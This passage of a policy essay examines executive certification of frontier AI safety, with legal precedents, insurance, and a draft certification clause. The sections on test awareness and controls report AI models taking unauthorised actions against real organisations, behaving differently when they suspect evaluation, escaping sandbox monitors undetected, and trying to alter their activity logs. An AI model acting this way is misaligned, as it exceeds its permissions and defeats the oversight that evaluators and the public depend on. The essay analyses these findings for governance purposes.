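| Developers' own safety frameworks | Danger thresholds and safeguards that the company chooses | Usually about dates and required steps, but often not about whether a model has crossed a threshold. |

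Harmonised standards are technical documents, and companies that follow them are legally presumed to comply with EU law. The European Commission requested a set for the AI Act in 2023, mainly for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline, and later that year the Commission proposed postponing the duties that depended on the standards. The code of practice serves in place of the missing standards for the most capable general-purpose models, but developers who follow it set their own criteria for which risks are acceptable.

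Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined OpenAI's proposal for a federal law and concluded that much of what the proposal relies on does not exist. There are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or AI's ability to speed up its own development, and no certified assessors. The existing state laws, voluntary commitments and EU code do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. The FRONTIER Act would require compliance auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing approaches", but AI safety has no equivalent of the bodies that set them for financial audits.

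### Four statements an executive could sign

An executive could certify four things about a model, and some would be much easier to prove false than others.

| Statement | What would show it to be false | Can a prosecutor show this today? |
|---|---|---|
| The tests described were run. | Test logs, settings and the version of the model | Yes, if the company kept them. |
| The company followed its framework. | Dated decisions, compared with the version then in force | Yes for a missed date or step, but seldom for a matter of judgement. |
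| The controls work. | Failures in use or in tests | Only if the statement specifies a test and a failure rate. |
| The model is safe. | A disaster, or proof that the signatory did not believe it | Rarely before a disaster, and not always after one. |

Events at Anthropic show how a statement about tests can turn out to be false. In several cybersecurity tests, Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet and they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others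 as serious.

A certificate that these tests had run offline would have been false, and the company's own records would have proved it. But the person who signed it would probably have believed it, so he would have been liable only under a rule that required him to take reasonable steps to check it. An executive should certify which records the company searched and how, because no one could honestly promise that a search had found everything.

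### What test awareness does to a signed result

A true statement that a test was run can still reveal little about the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

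Suppose a model would misuse its access in 1% of real tasks. If it behaved the same way in tests, the chance of 1,000 clean runs in a row would be about one in 23,000, so a clean result would be strong evidence that its misuse rate was below 1%. Now suppose the model treats 960 of the runs as likely tests and never misuses its access in them. Only the other 40 runs give evidence of how it would behave in real tasks, and it would pass all 40 about two times in three. In either case, an executive could truthfully certify that the model had passed 1,000 tests.

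That is the worst case, because a model can suspect a test and behave as it would anyway. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) discusses a more relevant measure. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. It had in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot tell how far to discount a good test result.

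*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

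A developer could explain away a bad result by arguing that the model suspected the targets were not real and would have behaved better had it known they were. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a fault anyway, and a certification rule could require the same.

Competent assessors have already disagreed about how to interpret evaluation results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI differed over whether the reason was better training or awareness of being evaluated. Assessors could agree on what the models did and still disagree about what the models would do in real use.

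A certificate could at least require the company to state how often the model suspected a test and how the result changed when testers removed the clues, as Marsh's junior team did. It should also cover the integrity of the records. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to alter their own activity logs, although METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that they had succeeded in altering their written reasoning. That reasoning is also becoming less complete, so an investigator reading the logs would see less of how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only six-minute problems.

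### Certifying compliance with a framework the company can change

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several lapses in following its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) still lists in its record of changes to the policy. It had completed one set of evaluations three days after the policy's three-month limit. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as giving it several attempts. An executive who had certified full compliance would have signed a false statement, at least about the deadline, so a certificate needs room for exceptions. Anthropic thought the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed testing, so an evaluation three days over the old limit would now comply.

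Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made a larger change. It dropped the commitment, implied in earlier versions, to pause development if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote had already let the company lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but it now presents some of the stronger future ones as recommendations for the whole industry.

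Anthropic (2026) gave two main reasons when it published the new version. It argued that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. It also found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected, because the science of testing models could not establish whether a model had crossed them. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

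Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research shows the difficulty a signatory would face. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to write a detailed safety case once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. For the five weeks before that, an executive could have certified compliance under either reading, as the Wilmington Trust executives could with "past due".

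Anthropic's revision of its policy shows how easily a company could change its own standard to protect an executive who has to certify compliance. The executive might have to report in January that a model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards. If the company rewrote the threshold in February, the executive could truthfully certify in March that the same model complied. Nothing suggests that Anthropic revised its policy for this reason, since current AI laws do not require an executive to certify compliance. Anthropic also keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so a certificate would have to identify both the document and the version.

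Criminal penalties could further weaken developers' safety commitments. Williams and Freund report that the old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences were so serious. If a false certificate of compliance could lead to prison, company lawyers would have a similar reason to turn firm commitments into goals. Williams and Freund concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it would not follow, although they worried that it was still largely "grading its own homework". That is a fair defence of the revision, but it also means the public cannot tell from a certificate of compliance whether the rules were adequate.

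ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from an advocacy group, would have a federal regulator set minimum standards for every framework. The regulator could update the standards but could not reduce the margin of safety. This would stop companies from weakening their rules below the minimum, but it could also make an early mistake hard to correct. The FRONTIER Act would also set federal minimum requirements and require a developer to publish its reasons within 30 days of a significant change. A certificate could also list every change since the previous certificate and name any model that would have failed under the old wording.

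### Whether the controls work

Financial controls mostly guard against error and dishonest employees, whereas an AI developer's controls may have to contain a model that tries to evade them. How well such a control scores in testing depends heavily on the attacks used. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how testers generated them.

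Even a single experiment can produce very different figures. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what a model can do) while a monitor checked their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs in the weakest one. An executive could truthfully report either the 45% or the much more reassuring 16%.

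The statement "Our controls work" is too vague to certify. An executive could more safely certify that a monitor was on during every internal use of the model and that staff reviewed each alert within a day. Records could prove either claim false, but even if both were true, the monitor could still miss things.

### Whether the model is safe

AISI reports that developers cannot yet guarantee how their systems will behave, so no developer can honestly certify without qualification that its model is safe. Developers instead publish graded judgements. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because the cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain. The change does not prove that the earlier rating was wrong, and an executive who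 had signed that rating would not have lied.

Outside reviewers can't yet settle the matter either. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. A financial auditor, by contrast, can examine the underlying records and bank statements.

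Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would judge safeguards by whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose verifiers expect a model to bring $200 billion of benefits and a catastrophe to cost $10 trillion. The model passes if they put the chance of catastrophe below 2%. One verifier could estimate 1% and approve the model while another estimates 3% and rejects it, and no existing test could show which was right.

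The benefits are just as uncertain, and the developer has good reason to expect large ones. The benchmark also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even if the people who benefit are not those at risk. It is a poor standard for certification under threat of prison, because whether a model meets it depends on forecasts and values. It may still be a sensible way for a government to decide whether to allow a model, since refusing all risk would mean refusing every frontier model.

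Under the bill, the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for assessments, but each verifier would propose its own tests and metrics when it applied for a licence. Two licensed verifiers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model while following their approved plans. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to fall short of the benchmark, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Even a disaster would not prove the verifier wrong, because an event correctly judged to have a 1% chance of happening can still happen.

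Securities law can impose liability for misleading opinions. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a share-offering document is not false just because it proves wrong, but it can still mislead investors if it omits important facts about how the company reached it. A certification law could similarly require an executive who states that a model's risk is acceptable to disclose which tests the model failed and which of the company's experts disagreed. Hiding a dissenting report would then be the offence, and prosecutors could prove it from documents.

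### Whether standards or liability should come first

Khan's argument supports waiting for standards, though she does not discuss executive certificates. She writes that a duty to monitor something the field cannot define binds nobody until there is a way to measure it. Definitions can take years to settle. Four years after a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled meaning of a reportable incident. ARI also wants standards first, with government examiners checking compliance because there is no healthy market in private verifiers. If a legislature created the offence before settling the definitions, honest executives could face an unpredictable risk, and dishonest ones could use the ambiguity as a defence.

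Others would let standards develop over time. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving detailed technical standards to licensed verifiers, who can change them as the technology changes. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that verifiers chosen and paid by developers may be lenient. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would have a reason to demand better tests because their own money would depend on their assessments, but they would have few past losses on which to base premiums. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), warns that acting too early could entrench bad rules, while acting too late could leave society exposed to serious harm.

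Finance after 2002 is the best available test of the claim that liability produces standards. Executives signed their first Sarbanes-Oxley certificates, which covered controls, in August 2002. The SEC did not define internal control over financial reporting until June 2003, when it also told companies to evaluate their controls against a recognised framework. The new audit regulator issued a detailed standard for auditing controls in 2004, but companies complained that it was too expensive to follow, and a workable replacement came only in 2007.

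The history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act only partly supports the liability-first view. When the Act passed in 2002, COSO's framework was already ten years old, US law had required listed companies to keep internal accounting controls since 1977, and there was a large accounting profession to do the work. The Act made companies adopt a framework that many had ignored and pushed regulators to fill in the details, but it did not have to create a way of measuring whether accounts were accurate. Nobody has yet created a comparable way of measuring AI safety.

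Regulators, rather than prosecutors, wrote the detailed standards, because the Act required yearly reports on controls, with an outside audit at larger companies. Courts were much slower and did not rule clearly until 2016 that signing a false section 302 certificate broke the SEC's rule. The Wilmington Trust prosecution showed that the meaning of "past due" was unclear but did not settle it. If an AI certificate were introduced before its standards, a regulator would therefore need the power to define its terms and a deadline for doing so.

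Congress attached the new prison terms to certifications of the accounts, which already had detailed rules. It left certifications of controls, whose standards were still developing, to civil enforcement by the SEC. An AI law could divide penalties the same way, with criminal penalties for lying about which tests were run or the results, and civil penalties for careless claims about controls until controls can be measured reliably.

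## Who pays when an executive is charged

Marsh, the hypothetical chief executive who signed a false certificate without asking questions, risked a fine under a reasonable-steps rule, but he might never have to pay it himself. Most senior executives have three layers of protection against the cost of a case. The company usually pays their legal fees during the case (advancement). Afterwards, it may bear the final cost of legal fees, settlements and fines (indemnification). Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance reimburses the company for these payments, or pays the executive directly if the company cannot.

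### Paying the lawyers before the verdict

Section 145 of the Delaware Code governs many large US companies, including Anthropic. It lets a company pay an officer's defence costs before a civil or criminal case ends, provided the officer promises to repay them if he turns out not to be entitled to indemnification. The officer does not have to put up security. Many companies commit to these payments in their bylaws or by contract. A company normally cannot escape a commitment in its bylaws by changing them after the conduct in question.

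Companies pay an executive's legal fees before the verdict because a defence can cost millions of dollars. An innocent executive who got no help until acquitted might plead guilty because they couldn't afford a trial. The payments can continue after a conviction, until the last appeal ends.

A company can be obliged to pay for the defence of people accused of defrauding it. Charlie Javice sold her student-finance company, Frank, to JPMorgan for $175 million. A jury convicted her and a colleague, Olivier Amar, of defrauding the bank, and she was sentenced to seven years in prison. The sale agreement required JPMorgan to pay for their defence, and the bill had reached $115 million by the time of her sentencing, Fortune (2025) reported.

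JPMorgan refused to pay about $21 million of the legal bill (Ra, 2026), objecting to duplicate entries and to expenses such as gummy bears and a birthday cake. In *Javice v. JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A.* (2026), a magistrate in the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the bank had to show "clear abuse", a test he compared to proof beyond reasonable doubt, and had not done so. He added that a company must keep paying even if the executive will never be able to repay. Javice and Amar's sentences included an order to reimburse the bank, but the bank is unlikely to recover much, according to a Bloomberg Law report quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

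A legislature would find it hard to ban companies from advancing legal fees in criminal cases. Federal prosecutors once pressed the accounting firm KPMG to stop paying the lawyers of former partners and employees charged over tax shelters. A judge found that the government had interfered with the defendants' right to counsel and dismissed the charges against 13 of them, and an appeals court agreed in 2008. A statute is different from pressure by prosecutors, but defendants would make the same argument against it.

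### When the company may bear the cost for good

In *Hermelin v. K-V Pharmaceutical Company* (2012), the Delaware Court of Chancery explained that Delaware law sets two limits on indemnification and lets companies set their own terms between them.

| Result of the case | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The officer succeeds, for example through an acquittal or dismissal. | It must pay the officer's legal costs. |
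| The officer does not succeed but acted in good faith. | It may pay legal costs, settlements and fines. |
| The officer does not succeed and acted in bad faith. | It must not pay. |

To meet the good-faith test, the officer must also have reasonably believed that he was acting in the company's interests, or at least not against them. In a criminal case, he must also have had no reasonable cause to think his conduct unlawful. If prosecutors drop one charge because the officer pleads guilty to another, he has technically succeeded on the dropped charge.

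Since 2021, a company's duty to pay the legal costs of an officer who defends a case successfully has covered only certain senior posts, such as chief executive and finance chief. A head of safety would not automatically qualify, so one who has to sign an AI certificate should ask for a contract that promises the same protection.

Marc Hermelin, a former chief executive of K-V Pharmaceutical, pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours after the company distributed oversized morphine tablets. He spent 15 days in jail and paid $1.9 million in fines and forfeitures. His contract required K-V to indemnify him wherever Delaware law allowed it. The court held that he had plainly not succeeded in defending the criminal case. But the offences required no proof of fault, so his plea did not establish bad faith, and he could still recover the $1.9 million unless K-V proved at a trial that he had acted in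 bad faith.

A jury convicted Scott Harkonen, the former chief executive of the drug company InterMune, of wire fraud, which requires an intent to defraud. He had reworked the data from a failed clinical trial and issued a press release presenting the results as good news. In *InterMune, Inc. v. Harkonen* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that the conviction established that he had acted in bad faith, so the company could not indemnify him. A presidential pardon in 2021 made no difference, because it forgave the crime without overturning the verdict.

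A penalty is easier to pass on to the company when the offence is easier to prove. An executive convicted of knowingly signing a false AI certificate would normally lose any right to indemnification by the company. One fined for failing to take reasonable steps would usually keep that right, because a careless executive can still have acted in good faith. A law that fines executives for carelessness needs to ban companies from indemnifying them for those fines, or the company will probably pay.

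The company's internal decision is also a weak safeguard. When a serving officer asks for indemnification, the directors not involved in the case usually decide whether he acted in good faith, though they may leave the decision to independent lawyers or to shareholders. These directors may have worked with him for years. Courts have rarely examined an officer's good faith after a settlement, because the executive, the company and its insurers usually negotiate the settlement together and have no reason to reopen it.

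### How the insurance works

A directors and officers (D&O) policy usually has several parts. "Side A" pays executives directly when the company is insolvent or legally barred from indemnifying them. "Side B" reimburses the company when it does indemnify them, which protects its balance sheet, as i-law's *Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Directors Liability* explains. Listed companies often add "Side C", which covers the company itself against claims by investors. These parts commonly share one limit, and legal costs count towards it, so a long investigation can leave little money for a settlement.

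Delaware lets a company buy insurance against liabilities it could not lawfully indemnify. The main restriction comes from the policies, which exclude fraud and deliberate crime. InterMune's policy excluded a "deliberate criminal or deliberate fraudulent act", but only once a judgment or final adjudication had established it. Until then the insurers had to pay, and they funded most of Harkonen's defence. After his conviction they demanded part of the money back from InterMune, and arbitrators ordered the company to repay it.

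Requiring a final judgment stops an insurer from dropping an executive as soon as somebody accuses him of fraud. Delaware's rules for captive insurers, which are owned by the companies they insure, also require the finding to come from the case against the executive, after all appeals, and not from a separate lawsuit in which the insurer tries to prove the fraud. One person's guilt also does not remove another's cover, so an honest finance chief stays insured if the chief executive goes to prison.

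A guilty plea counts as a conviction once the court accepts it. It normally triggers the exclusion if the crime involved deliberate wrongdoing, but a plea like Hermelin's may not. A civil settlement without an admission leaves no finding of fraud, so the insurer will usually pay. This gives guilty executives a strong reason to settle. Coverage is less predictable after a deferred prosecution agreement, which avoids a conviction but often contains an admission, so it depends on the wording of the policy.

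### What executives must bear themselves

Executives must serve prison sentences and industry bans themselves. Insurance policies generally exclude criminal fines, and a Delaware company can pay them only if the executive acted in good faith. Listed US companies may not indemnify executives for pay recovered after a restatement, and an appeals court has also barred indemnification for section 304 clawbacks. When the SEC settles with an executive, it usually requires the executive to promise not to seek reimbursement for the civil penalty.

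British law goes further. *Companies Act 2006, Section 234* (2006) bars a company from indemnifying a director for a criminal fine, a regulatory penalty or the cost of defending a criminal case that ends in conviction. The FCA's *GEN 6 Insurance against financial difficulties* forbids financial companies to pay an FCA fine for any present or former employee, director or partner, or to arrange insurance against one. Barclays therefore could not pay Jes Staley's £1.1 million fine. Companies may still insure the cost of defending FCA enforcement action.

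These two British rules would leave a gap for AI developers. The Companies Act rule restricts indemnities for directors, but a head of safety may not be a director. The FCA's rule covers every employee, but only for fines the FCA imposes. A British AI law should include a rule like the FCA's for its own penalties.

New Zealand has banned insurance against workplace-safety fines since 2003. New South Wales followed in 2020, and Western Australia and Victoria in 2022. Companies in all four places can still insure their legal costs. An earlier South Australian case shows what worried legislators. In 2013 a court fined the director of Ferro Con, a steel contractor, $200,000 over a worker's death, and his insurer paid all but $10,000. The magistrate objected that the insurance had undermined the sentence, and refused to reduce the fine for the director's guilty plea.

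No study appears to have measured whether the bans made workplaces safer. The Australian states adopted them at different times, so a researcher could compare injury rates and safety spending across states before and after each ban. Until somebody does this, the case for the bans rests on the reasonable assumption that people take more care to avoid a fine they will have to pay themselves.

The US mine safety law doesn't ban companies from paying their managers' fines, so an operator may pay a manager's section 110(c) fine if state company law allows it. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which covers foreign bribery, bars a company from paying a fine imposed on one of its executives, "directly or indirectly". An AI law could copy that rule and also ban insurance against such fines.

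### An example with numbers

Suppose Marsh's model harms some of the company's customers. A regulator fines him $1 million for failing to take reasonable steps, he settles the customers' claims against him for $4 million, and his lawyers cost $6 million. The table shows how much he would pay himself under three sets of rules and circumstances. It also shows what he would owe if a criminal court had instead convicted him of knowingly signing a false certificate and fined him $1 million.

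| Situation | Legal costs: $6 million | Settlement: $4 million | Fine: $1 million | Marsh's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full indemnification | Company pays | Company pays | Company pays | Nothing |
| Ban on indemnifying or insuring fines | Company pays | Company pays | Marsh pays | $1 million |
| Insolvent company, with an $8 million Side A policy that excludes fines | Insurer pays | Insurer pays $2 million, Marsh $2 million | Marsh pays | $3 million |
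| Final conviction for a knowing offence | Marsh must repay the company | Marsh must repay the company | Marsh pays | $11 million |

In the last case, the company paid the lawyers and the customers before the verdict, and Marsh promised to repay the money if he turned out not to be entitled to indemnification. If he owns only $3 million and pays the fine first, the company recovers $2 million of its $10 million. Any insurer that had reimbursed the company could then demand its money back, as Harkonen's insurers did. Marsh loses everything he owns, but the shareholders or the insurer still bear most of the cost.

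The ban on indemnifying fines changes Marsh's share by only $1 million out of $11 million. The ban would matter more if the fine were larger, but a fine far beyond his wealth would be as hard to collect as the legal costs.

### How insurers have treated AI

General liability insurance covers businesses against claims such as injury and property damage. US insurers began adding exclusions for generative AI to these policies in January 2026 (Bauer, 2026, *Insuring the Fallback*). By August there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and no "admitted" product, meaning one that state insurance regulators have accepted, to replace the lost cover (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that the exclusions had since spread through professional liability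 policies too.

Other policies do not mention AI, so insurers and policyholders may dispute coverage after a loss. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market with no clear standard. Exclusions will also cause disputes, because many apply to claims "arising out of" AI. Courts often read that phrase broadly, so an insurer might refuse a claim in which AI played only a small part.

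For executives, the exclusions in D&O policies matter more. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for D&O and related policies, which removes cover for claims based on the use, deployment or development of AI. This exclusion would leave a supermarket chain with most of its cover but a frontier developer with almost none, because nearly everything the developer does involves AI.

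Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI liability. Bauer reports limits in the eight figures, or less than $100 million. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion of property damage, so even the largest of these policies would cover less than a tenth of such a loss.

Little is known about how well frontier developers' executives are insured. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims, but the report concerned the companies' liabilities rather than their executives'. A company that sells shares to the public must describe in general terms how it indemnifies and insures its executives, but it does not have to publish the policy's limit, price or exclusions. Anthropic's filing therefore need not show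 how well its signatories are protected.

The exclusions would do the most harm after a catastrophe. If the resulting claims bankrupted the developer, its promise to pay the executives' lawyers would be worth little. Side A insurance is meant for this situation, but a policy with an absolute AI exclusion would not pay. An innocent signatory could then face prosecution without the money for a proper defence. A certification law could prevent this by requiring developers to keep a separate fund or policy for signatories' legal costs.

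### Whether cover weakens deterrence

Insurance and indemnification weaken deterrence mainly for offences with lower standards of fault. In the example, Marsh pays nothing for his carelessness if the company can cover everything, although the investigation may still damage his career. Ferro Con's director paid a twentieth of his fine. Neither arrangement gives much protection to an executive who is considering a deliberate lie, because he would still face prison and would probably lose his cover on conviction.

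Defenders reply that insurers can supervise companies because the insurers' own money is at stake. Before selling a policy, an insurer could ask an AI developer who signs its certificates, what records support them and whether testers can report problems directly to the board. If the answers were bad, the insurer could charge more or refuse to sell.

The evidence from ordinary directors' and officers' insurance is discouraging. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed insurers, brokers and lawyers for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) and found that insurers considered how well a company was run when setting prices, but did almost nothing to monitor the company afterwards. Baker and Griffith also doubted that the price differences were large enough to change how executives behaved.

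Bauer's mathematical model helps to explain why an insurer's money is no substitute for its attention. It concerns professional firms that promise to pay for mistakes their AI tools make. A skilled firm can afford a larger promise than an unskilled one, so the promise tells clients something about the firm. The range of jobs for which this works is proportional to an amount that cannot exceed

W + (1 + λ)qK

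where W is the firm's own capital, K is the insurer's, λ is the insurer's mark-up and q is the chance that its audit reveals how skilled the firm is. Take a firm with $1 million of its own, an insurer with $20 million and a mark-up of 25%. If the insurer never looks, the maximum is $1 million, the same as without insurance. If its audits succeed 40% of the time, the maximum rises to $11 million.

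D&O insurance differs in many ways from the cover in the model, but the same problem would arise at a frontier developer. An insurer could audit the developer's records and procedures, but without settled safety standards it would learn little about how risky the developer's AI models are. An insurer whose policy excludes AI claims has no reason to do such an audit.

The argument about keeping capable people in the job is stronger, at least for legal costs. The judge in Hermelin's case thought competent people would refuse to lead companies if even scrupulous conduct exposed them to the full range of liability and legal costs. This is a judge's reasoning and not a measurement, but an executive can be acquitted and still have spent more on lawyers than she earned in the job. Stricter rules make this more likely. When the British government planned to make senior bankers prove they had taken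 reasonable steps, the law firm CMS expected in *The Banking Standards Report* that the bankers' defence costs would rise and that insurers would bear much of the increase.

An AI law can keep most of the benefit of both approaches if it lets companies and insurers keep paying for a signatory's defence but bans them from paying the fine. The signatory would repay the defence costs after a final conviction. Companies might respond by raising salaries. If Marsh had a 2% chance each year of a $1 million fine, an extra $20,000 a year would compensate him on average. He would still lose the full $1 million if the regulator fined him, so he would still have a reason to ask about the second test. A bonus awarded after the fine would remove that reason, so the ban should cover indirect payments too.

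## A draft certificate tested on events of 2026

A ban on paying an executive's fine is useful only if the law also defines what the executive can be fined for. The illustrative clause below does this for a frontier developer. It is not quoted from any law or bill, and a real statute would need definitions and procedures that it leaves out.

### An illustrative clause

1. Signatories. The chief executive and the most senior officer responsible for safety must each sign a certificate. Nobody may sign for somebody else.
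2. Timing. They must sign every six months. They must also sign before the developer first gives a new frontier model to staff outside the team testing it, and before it releases the model.
3. Statements. Each signatory certifies that:
   - the attached list includes every test of the model for catastrophic risk, by staff or contractors, with its conditions, the check that confirmed each condition, the result and the pass mark set beforehand
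   - the developer followed the attached version of its safety framework, apart from the listed exceptions
   - any public safety report on the model gives the same estimates as the full internal version, and the same doubts about them
   - the signatory has read every test team's report and every unresolved objection.
4. Records. The developer must keep the test logs, the records of those checks and all versions of its safety reports for five years.
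5. Doubts. Anyone who ran or reviewed a test may send an objection directly to both signatories and the regulator. The signatories must attach unresolved objections unedited.
6. Exceptions and corrections. Signatories who cannot truthfully make a statement must list the failure and a date for repairing it. The regulator may not fine anyone for a failure that they listed before it caused harm and repaired on time, unless it recurs. Signatories who discover an error must correct it within 15 days.
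7. Checking. The regulator may see any record without redactions. It also appoints an independent verifier, whom the developer pays and who chooses which records to inspect.
8. Sanctions. Anyone who knowingly signs a false certificate, or knowingly causes one, faces up to five years in prison. This includes a person who believes that a statement is very probably false and deliberately avoids finding out. A signatory who fails to take reasonable steps to make the certificate accurate faces a fine and a ban. Neither the developer nor an insurer may pay the fine.

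### Reasons and alternatives

| Point | Main alternative | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | The safety officer alone | The chief executive controls the budget and the release date. |
| Statements | A certificate that the model is safe | Investigators can check which tests the company ran, but not yet whether the model is safe. |
| Records | Letting the company decide what to keep | The company would have little reason to keep a record that contradicts the certificate. |
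| Exceptions | No release without a clean certificate | Executives under pressure to release a model would have a strong reason to sign a clean one. |
| Sanctions | Prison for carelessness too | Hindsight makes an unasked question look obvious, and the duty is much wider than answering a regulator. |

The choice about exceptions would let a developer admit a serious fault and release the model anyway. The regulator would need a separate power to stop the release.

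The main alternative on timing is to require a signature only at release, which would miss models that a company never releases. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had no plan to release a model that appeared more powerful than its best public one. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Staff could use such a model to build its successors without any executive having signed for it. But developers train many experimental versions, and signing for each would soon become a formality, so the duty to sign begins when a model leaves the team testing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already describes a review before internal deployment, and the company could attach the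 certificate to that review.

Staff could send their doubts through their managers, but one manager can easily stop them, as Marsh's did. Anthropic's decision to raise its risk rating in August "was genuinely contested inside the company", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had asked a Claude model to review the risk assessment, and the public learned of the disagreement from that review. The review also called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. Under the clause, the people who disagreed could have attached their own reasons. Those reasons would go to the regulator in confidence, since a detailed objection may contain trade secrets.

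The alternative to checks by a regulator is to let the developer decide who reviews its work and when. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, an outsider had to review a risk report only if it was significantly redacted and covered a "highly capable" model, which Williams and Freund describe as a very high bar. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. METR reviewed parts of it anyway, with access that Anthropic granted voluntarily. A regulator with full access would not depend on the developer's goodwill, but it would have to protect the secrets it holds.

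### How published proposals compare

The most developed precedent is the June 2024 text of California's SB 1047, which would have required an annual certificate under penalty of perjury. The draft clause leaves out that bill's claim of "reasonable assurance" against disaster.

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint posted in February, takes four elements from the 2002 Act: personal certification, independent audit, an oversight body and internal controls. The proposal is at a much earlier stage than a bill. It covers companies' claims about what their models can do as well as their safety tests, and much of its argument concerns harm to individual users, including suicides linked to chatbots. It would also require companies to disclose humanlike features and stop them from shifting blame onto an AI system by treating it as a legal person. The clause is narrower and would not cover a misleading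 advertisement for a chatbot, but its signatories would have a shorter and more definite list of things to check.

In an academic proposal, Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could certify developers' safety practices, following the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps nuclear operators' liability for accidents. The prospect of capped liability would encourage developers to document their work. The government would certify the company, whereas the clause requires an executive to make the certification to the government. The proposal might win more support from industry, but a federal certificate alone would not expose any named person to penalties.

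A senior managers regime for AI companies could start from the four roles in the EU code of practice. Anthropic could easily name someone, because it already has a "responsible scaling officer", Sam McCandlish. The clause takes its fines for carelessness from the UK regime but does not require the regulator to approve signatories. Approval might keep out unsuitable people, though a new regulator would have little basis for judging candidates.

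### The August risk report

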